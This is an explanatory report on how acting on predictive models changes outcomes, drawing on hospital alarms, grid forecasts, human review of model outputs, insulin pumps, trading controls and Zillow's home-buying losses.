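Suppose the hospital sets its alarm to sound when the predicted risk is above 30%. After a year of successful treatment, the records show that only 20% of patients like the 100 flagged ones deteriorated. A model retrained on those records predicts a 20% risk for such patients, so the alarms and the extra treatment stop, and the number who deteriorate rises from 20 back to 40 in every 100. Retraining on that year's records brings the alarms back, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

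Adding treatment as an input does not reliably solve this. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, so a model may learn to associate treatment with danger and predict higher risk for patients whom treatment has made safer.

A study by Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Acting on one model can also degrade another. A new model of deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already acting on a model of kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries also changes who dies. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients predictions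 have affected. Without such records, a later developer can't tell which outcomes to correct or leave out.

Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA, a national score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors had been able to see version 3 scores since about 2012, and the developers trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018. If doctors had prevented admissions among patients with high scores, version 4 would underestimate the risk for similar patients. Public Health Scotland calculated version 3 scores for almost the whole population, so the developers had no unaffected group for comparison.

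Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, so a patient who scores 40% on version 3 and 20% on version 4 would still appear as 40%. This slightly reduces accuracy and calibration, but it guards against underestimating risk, which is the more dangerous error. It is less suitable as a permanent solution, because a patient whose risk has truly fallen would keep the old, higher score.

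### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Economists have studied the idea since at least 1928, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). The hospital's alarm is partly self-defeating, but predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's model then looks more accurate than it would have if the bank had not acted on it.

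Ordinary training looks for the settings θ (theta) that give the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. With performative predictions, the data depend on the model in use. If D(θ) is the data that result from using a model with settings θ, retraining works like this:

new θ = the settings with the smallest average error on D(old θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Suppose patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat a share of them equal to the predicted risk. The first model predicts 50%, so doctors treat half the patients and the average risk falls to 30%. A retrained model predicts 30%, so doctors treat fewer patients and the risk rises to 38%. With further retraining, the predictions go to 38%, 35% and 36%, and settle just below 36%.

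The stable prediction is accurate, but about 36% of patients suffer the event when it is used, compared with 30% under the first model, whose predictions looked much too high. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues raise the same objection to stability as a goal. When people use a score to decide on treatment, they usually need the risk without the extra treatment, even though that figure won't match the outcomes.

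Retraining settles in this example because changing the prediction by 10 points changes the risk by only 4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. The hospital's 30% threshold violates the first requirement, since lowering a score from 31% to 29% stops treatment altogether. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, there may be no single stable model.

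### Ontario's peak days

Electricity demand in Ontario, Canada, is a real example from outside medicine. Under the province's Industrial Conservation Initiative, part of a large customer's bill depends on how much power it uses during Ontario's five highest-demand hours of the year. The province's grid operator, IESO, runs a web page called *Peak Tracker* that gives these customers demand forecasts and shows which hours might rank among the top ten. Customers use the forecasts to decide when to cut their use, which lowers the peak.

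IESO's *Increasing consumer participation helping meet peak demand* (2017) estimates that these customers cut peak demand by 1,500 MW in one hot week in September 2017. Monday's peak was 21,786 MW, so a forecast that correctly predicted demand without the cuts would have been about 7% too high. If the operator had lowered its published forecasts to remove that error, customers might have seen no reason to cut, and demand could have exceeded the new forecast.

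The operator now uses two forecasts for the next day's market. IESO's *Treatment of Industrial Conservation Initiative Load in the Day-Ahead-Market* (2025) explains that since June 2025, the price calculation has used average demand and assumed that customers will cut their use. The calculation that ensures enough power plants will be running uses peak demand and allows for uncertainty about what customers will do. If they cut less than expected, prices will have been somewhat wrong, but the province should still have enough power.

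## Does human review improve decisions based on forecasts?

Having a person check a model's output before anyone acts on it helps most when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, such as the date of a planned sales promotion. When the model is more accurate than the reviewer, letting the reviewer overrule it tends to make decisions worse. Reviewers also accept a lot of bad advice, and they respond less to repeated alarms. Few studies compare review with full automation in real use, so most of the evidence comes from company records and experiments.

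### When people change a forecast

Companies that make or sell goods often use software to forecast sales of each product, then let staff change the figures. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 such forecasts at four companies. At three of them, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

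*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and changed 61% to 92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and changed 8% to 14%. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

| | Naive forecast | Software's forecast | After the change |
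|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward changes | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, upward changes | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, downward changes | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, upward changes | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |

The retailer's downward changes mostly corrected a poor software forecast. Even with those changes, the forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value, so better software might have made the changes unnecessary. The manufacturers' downward changes produced forecasts that were much more accurate than repeating the last value, which suggests that their staff had useful information.

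The averages probably exaggerate the harm from upward changes. A forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low, so a few forecasts that are far too high can dominate the average. The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the median error, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the retailer's doubled even the median, from 21.2% to 43.2%.

Staff often changed forecasts in the wrong direction. When the retailer's staff made a small upward change, sales exceeded the software's forecast only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their large downward changes were in the right direction 82% of the time. Fildes and colleagues suspect that optimism is the cause, since people who plan a promotion tend to expect it to succeed. Office politics may also contribute. In an earlier study of a multinational company, 92% of forecasters thought that politics influenced their forecasts.

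The case for review is stronger when someone knows about a coming change that has no precedent in the data. *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (Olavson) describes how Google forecast its need for server parts. At first Google relied on forecasts from internal customers, such as the search and YouTube teams, and had both shortages and excess stock. It then developed purely statistical forecasts, which would have required three times as much safety stock to deliver on time. Past demand had jumped whenever a customer launched a product, so the models allowed for a jump at any time, although customers often knew when the next one was coming. Eventually, customers, finance staff and operations staff met each month to compare the two kinds of forecast and agree on one. Safety stock fell to 60% of its original level, and deliveries were on time.

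This was not a controlled test of review. Google never used the purely statistical forecasts. When it introduced the monthly process, it also changed what the models predicted and found that most customers did not need cover for such a wide range of demand. Those changes alone would probably have produced some of the saving.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

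A vendor can truthfully report that a model improves doctors' decisions even if the model would do better without the doctors. To choose between review and automation, a hospital needs to compare the decisions of doctors using the model with those of the model alone.

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. The combination outperformed both when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers, who used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

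| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so each time participants overrode the AI, they either corrected an error or made a new one. Accuracy dropped from 73% to 69%, so they made four more new errors than corrections for every 100 reviews. If they overrode the AI on 20 of those reviews, for example, they were right 8 times and wrong 12 times.

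Reviewing a very accurate model is hard because, as with detecting a rare fault, false alarms can outnumber the errors caught. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. That corrects 40 errors and creates 95, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89.5%. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding helps only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

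The pooled figures don't predict what will happen in a particular control room. Results varied widely between experiments, which researchers mostly ran on their own platforms with tasks they had chosen. The AI systems tested are also at least three years old. If models have since overtaken people at more tasks, human review may now worsen decisions more often.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

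Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians. Their diagnoses became 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the AI's advice was systematically biased, and images explaining the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit, on average, from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence.

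Newer evidence from 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where clinicians used a language model, shows that much bad advice can pass through human review. Reviewers later judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final records. Some clinicians might have written the same thing without the model, so these figures don't isolate automation bias. Using the model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters. A later randomized trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

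The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a model's advice even though it is more accurate than their own judgment. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept changing a statistical forecast even while a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. The participants who spotted fake hotel reviews also relied too little on the AI, since they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

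If hospital staff override 10% of a model's recommendations, they may be catching its errors or rejecting good advice, and the hospital can't tell which from the override rate alone. It could find out by giving staff training cases with known answers, in which some of the advice is correct and some is incorrect. Good reviewers should accept nearly all the correct advice and reject most of the incorrect advice. Training that only warns staff about automation bias may just make them reject more advice, whether or not it is correct.

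### When alarms repeat

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people to respond less to alarms as they receive more of them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that staff accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that doctors respond less to a computer's prompts as a series of colonoscopies goes on. Having other staff sort the alerts first can reduce the number that reach doctors, but it shifts the work to those staff.

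A lower response rate is not always harmful. A nurse who has just examined a patient can reasonably ignore the same alarm 15 minutes later. The danger is that staff also stop checking new alarms because most earlier ones were false.

Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive alarm less useful. Suppose a sepsis model catches 60 of 100 cases with 400 alarms, and staff respond to 90% of the alarms, reaching 54 patients with sepsis. The hospital then lowers the threshold, so the model catches 75 cases but produces 1,500 alarms. If staff respond to only 60% of these, and cannot tell the true alarms from the false ones, they reach 45 patients with sepsis. A test of sensitivity alone would rate the lower threshold as better because it ignores how staff respond.

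### The TREWS sepsis alarm

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses electronic health records to warn doctors and nurses about possible sepsis. Adams and colleagues evaluated it in 2022 across several hospitals and more than 590,000 patient encounters. When a clinician confirmed an alarm within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did. Prompt confirmation may have saved lives, but this comparison does not show that it did, although the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the difference as a reduction in mortality.

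The clinicians decided which alarms to confirm, so the two groups of patients probably differed from the start. Suppose 500 patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of dying, while another 500 have confusing symptoms and an 18% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the alarms for patients with typical symptoms and 30% for the others. Suppose also that prompt confirmation does not affect survival.

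| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with typical symptoms | 350 | 150 |
| Patients with confusing symptoms | 150 | 350 |
| Deaths | 62 | 78 |
| Mortality | 12.4% | 15.6% |

Mortality is 3.2 points lower in the confirmed group even though confirmation had no effect, and that gap is almost the same as in the real study. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside. Busy shifts could also delay confirmation and make the rest of a patient's care worse. But if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias could run the other way, and the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points.

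A hospital can learn more by assigning the alarm at random. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial that did this at one centre in Thailand. With the alarm, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that the alarm speeds up treatment, but it doesn't show on its own that the alarm saves lives. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured any real-world results of using an alarm.

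The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that, across 18 studies, patients' risk of dying was 19% lower with an alert system. This too is an association. The measured benefit also depends on what a hospital used before. At one hospital, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced an older alert that popped up whenever a patient met fixed criteria, so a before-and-after comparison there would measure the improvement over the old alert.

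These comparisons are between clinicians with and without an alarm, or between quick and slow responses, so none of them tests whether a clinician's review is better than automatic treatment.

### Can oversight rules make a bad system look safe?

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such laws, proposals and other policy documents. He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect, such as notice when a prediction is wrong, so the policies make faulty algorithms acceptable without fixing them. If a decision then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the junior employee who approved it.

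Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, including evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. He does not want to leave the decision to the algorithm alone.

The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people improved on the AI when they were better at the task than it was. This weakens the claim that oversight generally fails, but it supports the demand for evidence that oversight works, because an agency has to find out whether its own reviewers are better than its algorithm.

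Defenders of oversight also point out that it has purposes other than accuracy. A person who loses a benefit or is refused treatment may want someone to listen to an objection and take responsibility for the answer. A reviewer who rarely improves a prediction can still do this, but only with enough time and authority to change the outcome, because a hurried approval neither improves accuracy nor gives the objection a proper hearing.

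Reviewers can also audit a large sample of decisions afterwards, instead of checking each one as the model makes it. They can then work without time pressure and find weaknesses that don't show in a single case, such as those in Epic's first sepsis model. Audits come too late for the people already affected, so they suit reversible decisions best.

Green argues that organizations can satisfy an oversight rule without improving any decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that an inspector can check documentation or cybersecurity against a standard, but effective oversight is much harder to test this way. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises a similar concern that human involvement under European law can look like oversight without being effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that rules aimed mainly at developers do too little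 about the workplace conditions that lead people to rely on a model too much.

### What a reviewer needs

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that, besides being present, a clinician needs the knowledge and attention to judge the output, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. This argument and the evidence on forecasts suggest five requirements for a useful reviewer.

Staff must evaluate 24 to 69 high scores from version 2 of Epic's sepsis model for each correct four-hour warning. If each evaluation takes three minutes, that is 1.2 to 3.5 hours of work per correct warning. A hospital that does not provide those hours should expect staff to approve or dismiss alarms without examining them. Olavson considers review impossible for forecasts that update at least daily. That view is reasonable for a shop with thousands of products but too strict for a grid control room,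 where staff work around the clock.

A reviewer can improve a forecast by adding information the model lacks, but one who sees only the model's inputs can add little unless the model uses them badly. Google's customers, for example, knew their launch dates, and the city's grid operator might know that a data centre will run a large job on Tuesday evening. Reviewers should record this information as the reason for each change so that the forecasting team can later add it to the model.

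Staff need to be allowed to reject an output without risking their careers. If a manager punishes every override that turns out badly but never questions the approval of a bad recommendation, the safe choice for staff is to approve everything. Rules that require reasons only for overrides, as Australia's grid operator has for its reserve warnings, also favour approval. Requiring reasons for a sample of approvals as well would make the incentives more even.

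Someone who has not forecast demand by hand for two years may be unable to recognize a bad forecast or take over when the model is switched off. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list this loss of skills among the long-term effects that researchers have barely measured. Regular exercises without the model are still worth the effort, because the alternative is to discover during a winter storm that nobody can do the job.

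To learn whether overrides help, the operator can store the model's forecast, the changed forecast and the outcome, then compare the errors by the size and direction of the change. At one retailer, such records would have shown that upward changes were doubling the error. But participants in Lim and O'Connor's study ignored such feedback, so the operator may also need a rule, such as banning changes below 5% or halving all upward ones, which it can first test on past records. Feedback is harder to interpret in hospitals, because successful treatment can make a correct alarm look false.

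### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

A reviewer with limited time should see the cases where a second opinion is worth the most, which are not always those where the model is least certain. For example, the city's operator can buy standby power for 20,000 to prevent a loss of 400,000. Without review, the expected cost is the smaller of 20,000 and the predicted risk of a shortage times 400,000. A perfect reviewer would buy standby power only on evenings with a shortage, so the expected cost would be the predicted risk times 20,000.

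| Predicted risk of shortage | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with a perfect reviewer | Most that review could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| 30% | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

Review can save the most when the predicted risk equals the 5% threshold for buying. Suppose a real reviewer achieves a tenth of the possible saving and each review costs 1,000. Review is then worthwhile only if the possible saving is above 10,000, which happens when the predicted risk is between about 2.6% and 50%. On other evenings, the software can decide by itself.

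There is little direct evidence on how well people and AI perform together when each is assigned separate parts of a task in advance. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled tested this arrangement. On average, the combination did better than either people or AI alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

Referral also depends on the model's probabilities being calibrated, and it fails if the model assigns high probabilities to wrong answers. Suppose a model handles 1,000 yes/no decisions. It assigns a high probability to its answer in 900 of them and gets 18 of those wrong. It would get 30 of the other 100 wrong, but it refers them to reviewers, who get only 15 wrong, so referral reduces the total errors from 48 to 33. Then conditions change, and the model gets 90 of the 900 wrong while assigning the same high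 probabilities. The reviewers still receive only the other 100 cases, so they can't correct any of the 90 errors.

This happened with the three worst models in Lee's study of business orders. The operator can catch some of these failures by also referring cases with unusual inputs to a person, such as temperatures well below any in the training data. This rule could have sent some of the worst demand forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott for review. It would not help when the inputs look normal but their relation to the outcome has changed.

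The operator should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the model's high-confidence cases. In the example, a 5% sample is 45 cases. If the error rate on high-confidence cases is still 2%, there is only about a 1% chance that the sample contains four or more errors. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance is about two in three, and a second sample would probably confirm the rise. The reviewers should give their own answers before they see the model's, or automation bias may make them miss errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a related strategy that reduces automation bias by withholding some of the AI's recommendations. Working through ordinary cases unaided would also give the reviewers some of the practice they need.

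## When can a forecast safely trigger an action without prior approval?

Software can safely act on a forecast without prior approval when each action is small, mistakes show up quickly, and something other than the forecasting model can stop a run of bad actions. Automated insulin pumps and automated trading come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Zillow, an American property website, did not meet them when it used price forecasts to buy thousands of homes. It closed that business in 2021 with write-downs of up to $569 million.

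### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Taking too little raises blood glucose, which can become an emergency within hours or days, while taking too much can lower it so far that the person loses consciousness. Someone who doses by hand decides how much to take several times a day and can't do so while asleep.

An automated system repeats a short loop:

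1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes.
2. A program called the controller forecasts glucose over the next hour or so.
3. The controller calculates how much insulin would bring the forecast back to the target, and subtracts insulin from earlier doses that is still working.
4. The pump delivers a small part of that amount, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a person's target glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre, the forecast is 200, and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. They need (200 − 110) / 50 = 1.8 units. If the controller may give at most 0.2 units every five minutes, it needs nine doses to deliver that amount, and it checks a new reading before each one.

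Now suppose the sensor is wrong and glucose would have stayed at 110. The first dose lowers it by only 10, which is harmless. But if the fault lasts for all nine doses, the person receives enough insulin to lower glucose by 90, to a life-threatening 20. A limit on each dose therefore gives people time to notice a fault, but protecting against a fault that lasts also requires a limit on the total.

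Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump system has several such safeguards. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), its algorithm raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery based on current and predicted glucose, and an alert warns the user about maximum insulin delivery. A separate calculator helps the user choose larger doses, such as those for meals. The user can also switch to manual mode, in which the pump follows a fixed programme of background insulin. If the sensor sends no data for 20 minutes, according to a summary by Innolitics, the system gives no more than the preprogrammed background dose until valid readings return.

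In December 2025, the FDA cleared an update that lets users stay in automated mode after they acknowledge one of the alerts. This is more convenient and avoids time without the algorithm, but it removes an occasion for users to take over. Insulet supported the update with software tests and a simulated trial. The simulation compared glucose control at a new, lower target with real results at the old one, so it can't show how people will respond to the changed alert.

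### Evidence that automatic dosing works

Few studies compare automatic action with human decisions, but some do so for insulin dosing. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults. Automated delivery increased the time glucose spent in the normal range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17 to 27 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

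Some of the gain from automated insulin delivery may come from the sensor rather than the automation. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults who needed dialysis spent 20 days with a fully automated system and 20 days with conventional insulin treatment. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time with automation and 37.7% without, and it was rarely too low in either period. During conventional treatment, though, the patients couldn't see their sensor readings, so the 15-point difference combines the benefits of automatic dosing and access to continuous readings.

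One patient had a severe low during the automated period of that trial, while the algorithm was not running. A single case proves little, but switching to the fallback can itself be dangerous.

### What the US regulator requires

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out conditions for controllers that calculate doses and command a pump. Several of them concern the devices around the algorithm:

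- The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the kind of patients and situations in which people will use the controller.
- The controller may take readings only from sensors that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, and may command only cleared pumps, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
- Treatment must stay safe when the connection drops and when it returns.
- The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
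- The controller must keep a record of its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections, so that investigators can work out what happened.
- A study must show that the intended users can operate the device safely.

The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after launch, to look for harms too rare to appear in a trial. In a trial of 300 people, a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would probably not occur.

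FDA's *Product Classification* also describes a narrower kind of controller that may only suspend and resume insulin. It can't cause an overdose by raising the dose, but it can still do harm if it suspends insulin that the person needs.

### A sensor that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott began a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they could give readings that were too low. The FDA alert lists 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 14 November. epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings* (2025) reports that about 3 million sensors were affected and that 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States. FOX 32 Chicago reports a later count of 860 injuries and quotes Abbott as tracing the fault to one production line. These counts cover harm that may be linked to the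 sensors, so the number of cases the fault caused could be lower, or higher if some went unreported.

The FDA's alert warns that people who believe a false low reading might eat too much sugar or skip insulin. An automated controller that received the same readings would also reduce or pause insulin. Requiring the user's approval would offer little protection, because the user would see the same wrong number.

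Most of the safeguards above would also miss this fault. The sensor is still sending data, so the system wouldn't fall back to the background dose. A check for impossible values wouldn't catch a reading of 65 when the true value is 140, because 65 is a possible reading. A limit on the maximum dose wouldn't help either, since the danger is too little insulin. Independent evidence, such as a finger-prick blood test or symptoms that don't match the reading, could reveal the fault. A controller could request a blood test whenever it has withheld insulin for unusually long.

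### Why nobody approves each trade

A trading algorithm may act on a forecast of a share's price one second from now. If a trader needs ten seconds to read and approve the order, the forecast is out of date before the order goes out. An algorithm can also send far more orders than a person could read.

Regulators therefore require a person to approve the algorithm instead of each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the technical standard for algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before use and after every substantial update. The firm must also test the algorithm separately from its live systems and set limits in advance on the number of products it trades and markets it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it builds up. The testing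 rules don't apply if an algorithm only suggests trades and people execute them manually.

Once the algorithm is running, several automatic controls replace approval.

| Control in RTS 6 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum order value and size | Blocks unusually large orders |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders the firm can send, change or cancel |
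| Repeat limit | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on |
| Risk limits | Block orders that would take the firm past its own limits |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff of unexpected trading within five seconds |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

Suppose a faulty algorithm sends the same order, to buy 10,000 euros of shares, 100 times a second. Every order has a normal price and size, so it passes the first two controls. The alert goes off after five seconds, and a trader needs another 25 to understand it and use the kill function. By then the firm has bought 30 million euros of shares. With a repeat limit of 200, the system stops by itself after two seconds, when the firm has bought 2 million euros of shares. If the shares then fall by 1%, the firm loses 20,000 euros instead of 300,000.

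Risk limits cap losses only indirectly, because they restrict positions and not price changes. A firm with a position limit of 10 million can lose 300,000 if prices fall by 3%, or 1 million if they fall by 10%. It can add a rule that stops trading once the day's losses reach a set amount, but a sudden price jump may push losses past that amount before it can sell. The kill function is similarly limited, because it cancels unfilled orders but leaves the firm with everything it has already bought.

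RTS 6 lets staff override a block on an order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must check the request and a designated person must authorise it, so the person who wants the trade cannot remove the limit alone. The people who monitor trading must also include someone who does not report to the trader.

Firms must also test their backup arrangements every year, and check that their systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. They must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and have another way to manage the positions it leaves behind.

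### The American rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The capital limit addresses total exposure and the other checks address individual mistakes, much as in RTS 6.

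Neither rule gives a number for the limits, because a sensible maximum for a large bank could bankrupt a small firm. A firm can therefore comply on paper with limits so wide that they never stop anything. For this reason, *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American broker regulator FINRA, lists periodic tests of the controls, on which the chief executive bases a yearly certification. A useful test would send deliberately faulty orders to a copy of the system and count how many get through.

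The evidence for automated trading is weaker than the evidence for automated insulin delivery. Randomised trials show that patients do better with automated insulin pumps, while the trading rules mainly show which precautions regulators consider necessary.

### How Zillow bought homes

In 2018 Zillow, known for its free computer estimates of home values, began using price forecasts to buy, renovate and resell homes through Zillow Offers. The algorithm was supposed to estimate a home's current value and predict how it would change (Fortune, 2022). Sellers paid a service fee of 5% to 9% for a quick sale, which finance professor Amit Seru told the Stanford Graduate School of Business was possible because the company could own the home while it waited for a buyer. The company therefore carried the risk that prices would fall before it sold.

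A simplified example, without fees, shows how an offer depends on the forecast. Suppose the company expects to sell a home for $400,000 after 50 days. It plans to spend $12,000 on renovation and wants a profit of $8,000. One employee's figure for the cost of holding a home was $225 a day, according to Inman (2021), which makes $11,250 for 50 days. The highest offer is then:

400,000 − 12,000 − 11,250 − 8,000 = $368,750

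If the home sells for 3% less than forecast, the profit of $8,000 becomes a loss of $4,000. If the sale also takes 84 days instead of 50, the loss grows to $11,650. The business could therefore survive only if its forecasts, made months ahead, were accurate to within a few per cent. Bloomberg Businessweek gives the Zestimate's median error in 2021 as 2% for homes already listed for sale and 6.9% for other homes. The 6.9% figure is probably more relevant because Zillow bought directly from owners, and it measures only the error in estimating a home's current value.

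### What happened to the human checks

According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow at first hired local estate agents to price each home and compared their figures with the algorithm's. A team at headquarters then vetted the offers. Zillow later cut back both checks to make offers faster and save money. In early 2021 its forecasts underestimated how fast prices were rising, so many owners turned down its offers. Zillow raised its offers in the second quarter.

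Investors who later sued Zillow gave a similar but more detailed account, which a judge summarises in the court documents in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). They allege that pricing analysts originally contributed to each offer, and that managers then added up to 7% to the algorithm's price under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with competitors. By their account, the number of homes bought more than doubled in a single quarter.

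These are allegations, but Zillow confirms part of them. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) explains that the company adjusted its prices during the boom to avoid offering sellers too little. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, the adjustments led Zillow to pay more for homes than it could later sell them for.

People were still involved in setting prices at Zillow Offers. Zillow weakened checks that might have lowered some individual offers, while people could still raise offers across the board. The changes favoured the result that managers wanted, as did the upward adjustments that optimistic staff made to sales forecasts.

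### The losses and Zillow's explanation

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. This added more than 6,600 homes to its stock. The homes it sold brought in about $387,000 on average, so at similar prices the added homes were worth about $2.6 billion.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said was far greater than the company had anticipated.

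The lawsuit will probably not resolve which account is right. KSL reports that Zillow's lawyers deny fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in October 2026, and *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*, from Law360, reports that Zillow agreed later that month to settle for $212.5 million.

### Was the forecast to blame?

One rival explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the people who accept an offer tend to be those who were offered too much. Mind Matters (2021) argues that owners can take advantage of facts about their home and street that no algorithm has, such as an awkward layout or an unpleasant neighbour.

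A company that buys homes at prices set by an algorithm can lose money even when the algorithm is right on average. Suppose many homes are each worth $300,000, and the algorithm offers $285,000, $300,000 or $315,000 with equal probability. Owners who know the true value refuse the low offer, accept the exact one half of the time and always accept the high one. The company buys half of the homes and pays an average of $310,000, which is $10,000 too much, although a test on all the homes would show an average error of zero.

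Suppose managers add 7% to every offer. Even the lowest offer is then about $305,000, so every owner accepts. Purchases double, and the average overpayment rises to $21,000. This would do no harm if prices rose by more than 7% before the resale, but it would be ruinous if they stopped rising. In this example, the increase in purchases that Zillow's managers wanted is also the clearest sign that the offers are too high.

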